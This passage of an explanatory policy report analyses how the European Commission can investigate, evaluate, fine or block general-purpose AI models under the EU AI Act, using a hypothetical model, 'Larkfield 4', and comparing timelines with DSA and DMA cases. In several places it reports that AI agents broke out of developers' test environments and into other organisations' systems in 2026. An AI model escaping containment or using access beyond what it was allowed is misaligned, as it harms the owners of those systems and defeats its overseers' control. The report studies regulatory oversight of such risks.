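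Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's previous work for the Commission, and its contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Every expert signs a declaration of interests and must protect confidential information. The provider concerned may submit reasoned objections to the choice, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objections clearly prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

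These checks may exclude some of the best candidates. Few organisations know how to test the most advanced models, and the Code of Practice encourages providers to hire them as external evaluators. A firm that tested Larkfield 4 in May could have a conflict of interest if the Commission wanted to hire it in September, and a contract with one of Larkfield's competitors would also count. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an expert with such a contract, but the Commission has to take the contract into account. This leaves room for judgement but also gives the provider a reason to complain. The Commission could reduce the problem by hiring evaluators on long contracts that bar them from working for providers.

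### Staff, money and test facilities

The AI Office has roughly 125 to 140 employees. AFP reported about 125 in October 2026, while Virkkunen had earlier told a member of Parliament that there were more than 140. The size of the safety unit, which handles the most advanced models, matters more for testing. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put it at 36 people, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) at 38, and Virkkunen's answer at more than 40. She added that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

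Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports. That figure covers model supervision alone, whereas many of the AI Office's 140 employees do other work, such as supporting innovation or supervising AI systems. If the safety unit were the only team supervising models, its staff would have to quadruple to reach 160. The actual gap is smaller because other staff handle matters such as copyright and documentation, but the published totals do not show how much smaller.

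If a thorough evaluation of one model takes eight people two months, 40 people with no other duties could complete about 30 evaluations a year. But they must also read safety frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents, hold dialogues and analyse replies to information requests. If that took up three quarters of their time, they could complete only seven or eight evaluations a year. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that the AI Office can investigate selected models but cannot routinely repeat every provider's tests.

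More staff may not relieve the safety unit. In November 2025 the AI Office planned to recruit another 53 people, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It wanted them for its expanded role in enforcing the Act and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that its resources did not match the scale and complexity of its tasks.

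The AI Office has also had difficulty with funding and recruitment. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared its €46.5 million with the £100 million the UK's AI Security Institute started with, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The comparison is from 2025, and the two sums may not cover the same period or work. Still, the UK institute was set up largely to study and test advanced models, while the AI Office has a whole law to administer. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

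The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and his subjects include model testing. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it, the German trade site etailment reported in September 2026, citing Heise. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but would not say which models it planned to test. The environments will have to contain the models as well as keep intruders out, because agents broke out of their developers' test environments that summer.

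The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission could not compel access then, but it can now. However, AFP linked the delay over Mythos to US export control orders, and an anonymous EU official admitted that the problem could arise again. A fine would be a poor remedy in such a case, because the provider might have to choose between breaking American law and refusing the Commission.

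The EU eventually tested Mythos, but AFP's report does not describe this as an evaluation under Article 92. As of early December 2026, no Article 92 evaluation was publicly known, but one could be under way in private because the article does not require the Commission to announce it. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Newsit.

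## What can the Commission order, and can it block a release?

If the Commission's questions or tests uncover a serious problem with Larkfield 4, the Commission can request changes to the model, fine the company, or order the company to stop supplying the model while officials investigate. This last order, called an interim measure, is the closest thing the Commission has to a power to block a release, and its legal basis is the most disputed of the three.

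### Requests to correct, restrict or withdraw a model

Article 93 gives the Commission its powers over the model itself. The Commission may request measures "where necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

| Measure | Example for Larkfield 4 | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Complete the documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative | None |
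| Reduce risk | Add a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions | A Commission evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restrict supply, withdraw or recall | Offer the model only to vetted laboratories, or stop offering it | None |

Only a request to reduce risk requires a prior Commission evaluation. If Larkfield's external evaluators found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, the Commission could not request a stronger filter based on their report alone. It would first have to evaluate the model under Article 92, although the report would be a good reason to do so.

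On the wording alone, the Commission therefore needs more evidence to request a better filter than to request the withdrawal of the whole model. Legislators probably did not intend this, but the recital on enforcement, which Springlex reproduces, links risk reduction to "identified systemic risks" and then mentions restriction, withdrawal and recall without conditions. Larkfield could argue that a harsher measure cannot require less proof. Proportionality would support this argument, because the Commission must choose the mildest measure that works and would struggle to show that a filter was not enough if it had never tested the model.

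Still, withdrawal without an evaluation would make sense in some cases, for instance if a provider refused to let officials test its model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for "serious cases". The Act's article on these measures has no such limit, but the Commission would probably have to reserve them for serious cases anyway.

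The table also leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. If Larkfield had skipped its adversarial testing, the Commission could not request the missing tests simply to enforce compliance, as it could with missing documentation. It would have to evaluate the model itself, restrict its supply, or start a case that could end in a fine. This gap is strange because the safety duties are the most important ones in the Act.

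Although the Commission "requests" measures, a provider cannot safely refuse, because the Commission can fine one that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. If Larkfield still kept its servers running, the Commission could impose a fine and go to court, but only Larkfield or its hosting company could turn the model off.

A company can also settle the matter in a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may open before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Larkfield might, for example, promise to limit the model's laboratory features to verified researchers. The company would avoid a finding that it had broken the law, and the Commission would get a safeguard without first evaluating the model.

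If a provider breaks binding commitments, the Commission can reopen the closed case, but Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine. To fine the provider, the Commission would probably have to prove the underlying infringement, which it had avoided doing by accepting the commitments.

### Formal proceedings and fines

To fine a provider, the Commission opens formal proceedings, which may come after months of questions, tests and requests for corrections. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

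- broken the Act's rules for model providers;
- ignored a request for information, or given incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refused access to a model for a Commission evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. If Larkfield's turnover were €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. At €2 billion, it would be €60 million. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the company has made, including those in the Code of Practice.

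Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for obstructing an inquiry is the same as for breaking the safety rules. But under EU competition law, the maximum is 1% of turnover for obstruction and 10% for the main infringement, so a company with a lot to hide may decide that staying silent risks a smaller fine. Larkfield could not lower its maximum fine under the AI Act by withholding a bad test result instead of admitting to it.

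Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The implementing regulation of July 2026 gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The provider also gets the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, can usually read the whole file under confidentiality terms. These limits on access matter because the evidence may include a competitor's test results or a complaint from one of the provider's own customers.

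If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company may comment first. The Commission can later reopen the case if, for example, it had relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. It generally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

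The Act is less clear about a provider that keeps refusing to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow until the company complies. But Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission could impose them, by what procedure or up to what amount. The final regulation did not fill this gap. Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, argued that a single fine may not make a company comply promptly. A company that earns more from a model each month than it expects to pay in fines could decide to wait.

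### Urgent orders before a case begins

In emergencies, the Commission can act faster than fines or requests for corrections allow. Article 5(3) of the Commission's implementing regulation lets it order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

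The draft of 12 March 2026 already contained the interim power. The provision, as quoted that month by the trade news site PPC Land (2026), is nearly identical to the final version. The Commission received both objections and support in the consultation that followed. It kept the interim power but lengthened the minimum period for replying to preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days.

To use this power, the Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety requirements or other public interests that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look at the evidence the provider appears to have broken the Act. It does not have to evaluate the model, obtain an alert from the scientific panel or prove intent or negligence.

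Danger alone is not enough for the Commission to use this power. Suppose that Larkfield tested its model properly, added sensible safeguards and then learned in July that a new trick defeated them. If Larkfield acted quickly to fix the problem, the Commission might have an emergency without an infringement. The Commission could argue that the safeguards had been inadequate under Article 55 from the start, but it would need evidence. It could also request a restriction under Article 93, which does not require an infringement.

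The Commission would find it even harder to use the power against a general-purpose model that it has not classified as a systemic-risk model. The provider's duties then concern documentation, copyright and similar matters, and a missing copyright policy would rarely create an urgent danger to health. The Commission would probably have to designate the model first so that the safety duties applied. The power would also be hard to use against models released before August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Until then there may be no infringement on which to base an order, even if a model proves dangerous.

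### Must the model already be on the market?

The Next Web's August 2026 headline, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), is right for a model already on sale, subject to the limits above. "Making available" covers every supply of a model, not only the first, so an order against it could end the sale of Larkfield 4 even if the model had been released months earlier. Uuk had asked the Commission to confirm expressly that interim measures apply to models already in use. The final text does not do so, but its wording leaves room for them.

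The Commission's power to block a first release is less certain. The word "preventing" naturally covers an unreleased model, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a strict reading, Larkfield 4 was not yet a regulated model in May 2027, and Larkfield was not yet its provider because it had not placed the model on the market.

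The Commission has good answers to this. The duty to notify before release would make no sense if the Act ignored unreleased models, and the safety duties cover risks from development as well as use. If Larkfield had failed to notify, or had trained the model without protecting it against theft, the Commission could point to an infringement that had already happened. Its case would be much harder if Larkfield had done everything required so far and officials only expected it to fail to comply on release day.

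The Commission could more easily block a new version of an existing model than a first release. It treats an improved Larkfield 4 built on the same pre-training run as the same model, so Larkfield could not claim that the Act did not yet apply, and the Commission could in principle stop the upgrade before customers received it. Many of the releases that companies announce every few weeks are upgrades of this kind, so the power to block them could matter more in practice than the dispute over first releases.

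### Hearings and the length of an order

Article 5(3) does not require the Commission to hear the provider first. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, objected to this in the consultation. It wanted providers to have the rights in Article 18(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on checking products on sale.

Providers of general-purpose models probably already have a right to be heard. Article 94 of the Act, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, applies Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 to them, with any necessary adaptations. Under Article 18(3), an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. In an urgent case,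 the Commission could therefore order a provider on a Friday to suspend its model and hear its objections the following week. Acting first would be harder to justify if the danger were less urgent.

The regulation also sets no maximum duration for interim measures, no fixed review and no deadline for opening proceedings afterwards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission must limit interim measures to a specified period, which it can renew. Without such a rule, Larkfield would have to rely on prompt review, proportionality and the courts to limit an order's length. Interim measures are temporary by nature, so an order that kept Larkfield's main product off the market for a year, with no case opened, would be difficult to defend.

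The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, whereas under the Digital Services Act it orders them during proceedings. Uuk called the restriction arbitrary and asked the Commission to remove it, because investigating complex models takes time and a danger may appear partway through. The Commission kept it. If officials discovered a new danger after opening a case against Larkfield, they would have to request a restriction under Article 93 instead. This gives them a reason to settle urgent questions before opening a case, and perhaps to delay opening one.

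### Did the Commission have the power to write this rule?

CCIA Europe's more serious objection is that the Commission cannot give itself this power. The AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council adopted, does not mention interim measures against model providers. The Commission added them in an implementing act. The Commission can use a delegated act to amend or add to non-essential parts of a law, but an implementing act is for applying the law uniformly (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The Court of Justice held in 2014, in a dispute over the EU's job-seekers' network, that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it.

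The two articles that authorise the regulation are narrow. Article 92(6) covers detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and Article 101(6) covers detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to keep a model off the market is not an evaluation and is hardly a procedural safeguard for the provider. The Commission can also issue it only before the proceedings begin.

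Other evidence supports CCIA Europe. The regulation's recitals, which should explain its main provisions, do not mention interim measures. By contrast, legislators wrote the Commission's power to order such measures against online platforms and the largest technology companies into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CCIA Europe adds that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation grant this power only for AI systems. If so, the Commission could have a stronger legal basis for acting against Larkfield's own chatbot, which the AI Office also supervises, but this would not affect customers using the model through the API.

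Uuk defended the power because failures in a widely used model can spread quickly to the products built on it, and because EU law allows precaution. These are good reasons for legislators to grant the power, but they do not show that legislators granted it.

Article 93 of the Act already lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, without first evaluating it or opening proceedings. Article 94 brings in rules that expressly allow urgent action without a prior hearing. On this reading, the implementing regulation creates no new power and only limits the urgent use of an existing one to cases of both serious danger and apparent infringement.

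Competition law offers a precedent. In its *Camera Care* order of 1980, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to have any effect. The measures had to be urgent, temporary and limited to what the situation required, and the company had to be able to challenge them in court.

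The reply is stronger for some orders than for others. A temporary stop on supply closely resembles the restriction that Article 93 allows. An urgent order to retrain the model or install a particular filter would let the Commission skip the evaluation that Article 93 requires before it requests such measures, and a court would have good reason to reject it. The Act also uses the word "requesting" for these measures, while the regulation uses "ordering", and Larkfield's lawyers would certainly raise the difference.

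Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but the article does not mention interim measures under the implementing regulation. If the two powers are separate, Article 101 does not clearly allow a fine for ignoring an urgent order. This is another reason for the Commission to cite both Article 93 and the implementing regulation whenever it stops a model.

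No court has ruled on this question. A short suspension of a dangerous model, with a hearing soon afterwards, has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. The case for a broad power to order whatever officials consider urgent is weak.

### Challenging an order in court

The EU courts can review all Commission decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page. Larkfield would normally have two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. In the annulment action, it could also argue that Article 5(3) itself is invalid, so the first serious order would probably bring the dispute over the Commission's authority to court.

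The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. When they review an order to stop supplying a model, they check whether the Commission had the power to issue it, followed the procedure, got the facts right and acted proportionately. Judges usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they still check whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

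Going to court does not suspend the order. Larkfield would have to apply separately for suspension and show that its case had some merit, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweighed the public interest in keeping the order. Lost sales are rarely irreparable, because money can compensate for them. A start-up with a single model could argue that it would go bankrupt before the judgment, but a company the size of Google could hardly argue that.

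A judge can grant a suspension quickly, but it may not last. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of its advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice restored the duty in March 2024. In a case about a model that might help someone make a weapon, the public interest would carry even more weight if the Commission had credible evidence.

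### How far this is from a licence

Under a licensing system, the company has to show that its model is safe enough, and the authority can keep the model off the market if it is not convinced. Under Article 5(3), the Commission has to show an urgent danger and a likely infringement, so the model stays on sale under the AI Act when the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose two competent teams test Larkfield 4 for help with biological weapons. One finds that it gives novices real help, and the other finds no effect. A licensing authority could withhold approval until Larkfield provided better tests. The Commission could ask for more information, evaluate the model or press the company to wait, but conflicting results do not show that Larkfield broke the law. If the Commission blocked the release with an interim measure, it would eventually have to support the block with stronger evidence or lift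 it.

Article 55 obliges Larkfield to assess and reduce its model's risks, so the Commission can sometimes show an infringement without proving that the model is dangerous. For example, a failure to test for biological risks could itself be an infringement. The Commission would still need some evidence of serious danger for an urgent order, but that might come from another laboratory's results or from an incident.

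The harder problem is getting the evidence in time. The AI Office may not receive the full Model Report until release day or later, and may not have tested the model by then. To block a first release, the Commission would need to have found an apparent infringement beforehand, perhaps through a whistleblower, an incident during testing or the company's replies to its questions. A licensing authority, by contrast, could refuse a release because the file was incomplete.

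## Can the Commission act as fast as new models appear?

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had opened no publicly known proceedings against a model provider, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Legal waiting periods explain very little of the delay, because the Commission must normally wait only a few weeks before it requests the withdrawal of a model or imposes a fine, and in an emergency it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

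### The shortest time the law allows

Most steps have no minimum length. The Commission sets the deadlines for answering a request for information and for giving officials access to a model. It must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, but Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board to respond. Article 93, on corrective measures, contains no time limits.

The periods that the Commission cannot shorten protect the provider's right to be heard. One comes from Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which Article 94 of the AI Act extends to model providers. The others are in the implementing regulation of July 2026. Most of them matter once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the last stage before a fine.

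| Step | Time the Commission must allow |
|---|---|
| Request for information | No minimum |
| Commission evaluation | No minimum |
| Request to change, restrict or withdraw a model | 10 working days for comments, or a hearing afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Interim measure | Probably the same, and these orders are urgent by definition |
| Fine | 21 days for a written reply to the preliminary findings |
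| Disclosure of a document that its owner calls confidential | One week to object, then at least one more week before disclosure |

The 21 days include weekends. They start on the next working day, and a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the following working day. If the Commission sent Larkfield its preliminary findings on Friday 3 September 2027, the period would run from Monday 6 September to Sunday 26 September, so Larkfield could reply until the end of Monday 27 September.

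Disputes over confidential documents can overlap with this period or add to it. Suppose the file contains a complaint from the company that sells laboratory software built on Larkfield 4. Larkfield's outside lawyers have a week after they see the full file to ask for a version they can show their client. If the software company claims that a passage is a business secret and the Commission disagrees, the company has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but must then wait at least another week before it discloses the passage. These three weeks could use up the whole reply period, so the Commission might have to extend it to let Larkfield respond.

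If none of the periods overlapped, they would add up to about eight weeks: two for comments on a corrective measure, three for the reply to the preliminary findings and three for a disputed confidentiality claim. The Commission would rarely need all eight. It can request the withdrawal of a model without imposing a fine, which leaves only the two weeks for comments, and an urgent suspension has no waiting period. It can also settle most confidentiality claims before it sends its preliminary findings, so the legal minimum for a fine is about three weeks after it sends them.

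### Why a real case takes longer

The legal minimum would rarely be enough for a dispute about a complex model. Whenever the Commission sets a deadline, its implementing regulation requires it to consider whether the company can properly exercise its right to be heard. A company can also ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. A court would be more likely to annul a fine if the Commission had given Larkfield only 21 days to answer hundreds of pages of test results.

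Most of the time goes into gathering evidence. Suppose the Commission wants Larkfield to add a stronger filter against dangerous biology questions, a measure that it can request only after evaluating the model. An efficient case might take ten weeks:

- two weeks for Larkfield to answer a request for information;
- one week for officials to study the answers and consult the Board;
- one week for Larkfield to set up access;
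- four weeks of testing, about as long as the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most external evaluations;
- two weeks for Larkfield to comment on the proposed measure.

The law fixes only the last two weeks. The rest is an optimistic illustration, because it assumes that Larkfield's first answers are complete, nobody objects to the experts, and the AI Office's small safety unit has people free to start immediately.

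Incomplete or missing answers could lead to another round of requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer the second. Article 91 does not require a second request, so the Commission would be choosing to give the company another chance.

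The Commission can also save time by ignoring replies that arrive after the deadline. If a company fails to identify its business secrets when asked, the Commission may treat the documents as not confidential. If arranging for outside lawyers to read the full file would cause a disproportionate delay, it may hand over redacted documents instead.

In May 2026, the Commission could not yet compel access to models. It had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model that had caused wide concern about cyberattacks, but still had no access to it, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being pressed. When asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman avoided the question. On 9 June, while the EU was still trying to examine Mythos, Anthropic published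 the safety documentation for a newer model, Mythos 5.

The power to compel access should shorten such talks, but not the testing.

### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

The public record of the first cases runs to early December.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first requests |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the incidents | – |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | – |
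| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 0 |
| 9 October | Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients | 46 |
| 6 November | The Commission sends both companies specific questions about the incidents | 74 |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies | 92 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings | 102 |

Two of these dates are disputed. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv reported them on Wednesday 26 August and quoted Virkkunen as saying the Commission had used its new powers that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also reported them on 26 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives Monday 24 August, which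 fits both reports.

Accounts also differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that it did so in October. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had sent specific questions on Friday 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The public learned in October who had received the first requests. The German news agency dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies without identifying them.

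Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two American companies. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin that month, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, were security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same as in August. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, counts two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November. The November date is therefore more likely, although officials may have approached the companies informally in October. Only KultureGeek gives a date for the replies.

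In its August requests, the Commission asked companies about their general practice on protecting models from theft by people or by AI, giving access to external evaluators, responding to outside safety recommendations and monitoring models after public release. It sent the copyright requests to more than 30 companies in the same week. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

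The November questions were narrower. According to DN, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices. It asked these questions, some of them basic, 99 days after Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July, and it had the power to demand answers during 96 of those days.

There are understandable reasons for the delay. Both companies had sent incident reports, and the AI Office may have hoped that these, with the August replies, would be enough. It also had to consider the dispute over whether the Act covers testing, because a badly framed demand could have led to the first court case with the Office in a weak position. But a request for information has no waiting period and requires no proof of an infringement, so it is difficult to see why the Office could not have sent its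 specific questions in August.

No statutory waiting period applied during the 102 days. During the first 74, the companies prepared their August replies and the AI Office studied them. OpenAI and Anthropic then took 18 days to answer the November questions. Officials had been reading those answers for 10 days when Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. At that point it had officially only sent requests. Bloomberg added that proceedings could increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. That risk gives the Commission another reason to check its case carefully, and possibly a reason to wait.

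### How long similar cases have taken

The Commission has not completed any cases under the AI Act, but it has several years of experience with two other digital laws. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, much as the AI Act requires of providers of systemic-risk models. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest technology companies use their market power.

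| Case | Opened | Outcome | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's reward programme (Digital Services Act) | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 |
| Apple's rules on how devices and apps connect with iPhones (Digital Markets Act) | 19 September 2024 | Binding instructions, 19 March 2025 | 181 |
| Apple's App Store rules (Digital Markets Act) | 25 March 2024 | Fine of €500 million, 23 April 2025 | 394 |
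| X's design, advertising database and data access (Digital Services Act) | 18 December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 718 |

TikTok Lite was an app with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos, and the Commission feared that the programme would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first giving the Commission a risk assessment. On 17 April 2024 the Commission demanded one within 24 hours. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them voluntarily two days later, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw the programme from the EU.

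The formal case therefore took 105 days, but the feature was gone after two days. Several things made the quick removal possible. The Commission could show that a document was missing, which is easier than proving that an assessment was bad. The programme was new, had been launched in only two member states and was not essential to TikTok's business. The company also had good reason to expect an urgent order.

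The X case was much harder. It began with a wide set of allegations, which the company contested. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024 but took almost 17 more months to fine X, and that decision covered only part of the case. The Commission was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content. In January 2026 it opened another investigation into X, over sexualised images made with the company's AI tool Grok. Help Net Security mentioned that investigation in August without reporting an outcome.

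The AI Act sets a five-year limitation period for fines but no target date for finishing a case. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission must try to finish an infringement case within twelve months, and its case against the App Store rules took about a month longer. The limit is six months for "specification proceedings", in which the Commission tells a company how to comply without accusing it of a breach. The Commission met that limit in the iPhone case. In January 2026 it opened two such proceedings to give Google's rivals access to AI features and search data, and AP's *EU steps in to make sure Google gives rivals access to AI* (2026) reported the same six-month limit.

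If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic on 15 December 2026, it would finish on 30 March 2027 at the speed of the TikTok Lite case, or on 2 December 2028 at the speed of the X case. The X case seems the closer comparison if the companies dispute whether the Act covers testing, because the Commission would have to win a legal argument as well as establish the facts. A company might offer commitments, as TikTok did, if changing its test environments cost less than a long dispute.

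These figures exclude the time before proceedings open. The Commission sent X its first formal request 67 days before opening that case, and sent TikTok its request about the rewards programme five days before opening that one. For OpenAI and Anthropic, 102 days had passed since the first requests and 28 since the questions about the incidents. Counting from November, the preliminary stage was still fairly short.

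### How quickly one model replaces another

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the lead in capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. Each lead typically lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change twice during a case as short as the TikTok Lite case, eight times during one as long as the App Store case, and about 15 times during one as long as the X case.

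A model usually remains its company's newest for longer than it leads the field, because the lead passes between competitors. Anthropic published the safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and released its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 84 days later. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, published results for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and 60 days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Both intervals are shorter than the 105 days the TikTok Lite case took, so even a case that fast could begin with a provider's newest model and end after the provider had replaced it.

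In the 102 days between the Commission's first requests and Bloomberg's report, three companies released or announced four new models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 eight days into the period (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, initially for selected customers (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), with access restricted at first.

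These three companies presented four leading models in the first 37 days. Google and Anthropic also released models from cheaper product lines, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 29 September, bringing the total to six. Sonnet 5.5 is arguably a leading model too, because it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. All six appeared before the Commission sent its specific questions on 6 November. Six is a minimum for the full 102 days, since the count stops on 30 September and covers only three companies.

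On 7 September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in the Artificial Analysis index, but by 29 September Opus 5.5 had overtaken both. If the AI Office had begun a four-week evaluation of the two models on 7 September, they would have lost first place before it finished.

### What the comparison leaves out

The number of new models exaggerates the difficulty of the Commission's task, because one case can cover a provider's practice across all its models. If OpenAI's test environments could not contain its agents in July, the weakness might affect the next model too, and one good remedy could protect several generations of models. The Commission seems to have designed its requests to examine such practices. It asked how companies protect their models, choose external evaluators and monitor use, and in November it asked how they had changed their practices since the incidents.

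Several of the releases may also legally count as the same model, if they came from the same pre-training run. Fable 5.1 could be an update to Fable 5 rather than a new model, although the name alone is not enough to tell. Releasing an update would not by itself make an open investigation irrelevant.

A model can also remain dangerous after it loses the lead. Customers may keep using it for months after a stronger one appears, especially if they have built products on it, and a fault that allows dangerous use still matters. The Commission can still fine the provider or ask it to withdraw the older version. Seven weeks is a useful measure of how soon officials must look at a different leading model, but a poor guide to how long the previous one remains in use.

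The AI Office can also use the months between notification and release to prepare its tests. The 102 days were still partly useful despite new releases, because answers about monitoring or external evaluation can help officials assess the models that followed. Informal dialogues may also have helped, but their results are not public.

On the other hand, the count starts on 24 August, more than three weeks after Anthropic's disclosure and longer after OpenAI's. It also ends at a possible opening of proceedings, after which the Commission would still have to establish an infringement and choose a remedy. The practices under investigation may change as quickly as the models. A company that breached its own test environment's limits in July could redesign that environment by December. If the Commission then took a year to reach a decision, it would be judging safeguards that the company no longer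 used, and it would have to assess separately whether the new ones worked.

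## Which risks can still be reduced after release?

How much harm the Commission can prevent after a model's release depends largely on how quickly the harm occurs, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the provider still controls the model when officials intervene. If the Commission needs ten weeks to get a safeguard improved, it may prevent most of the harm from one misuse and none from another.

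| Case | When the harm occurs | What a later correction can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model that the provider hosts | Over weeks or months, while users have access | Stop much of the harm still to come |
| Misuse of a model with published weights | For as long as copies exist | Make new copies harder to find |
| Lasting help to an attacker | Possibly long after a short exchange with the model | Keep the same help from the next attacker |
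| Harm during internal use | Before customers have the model | Make a repeat less likely |

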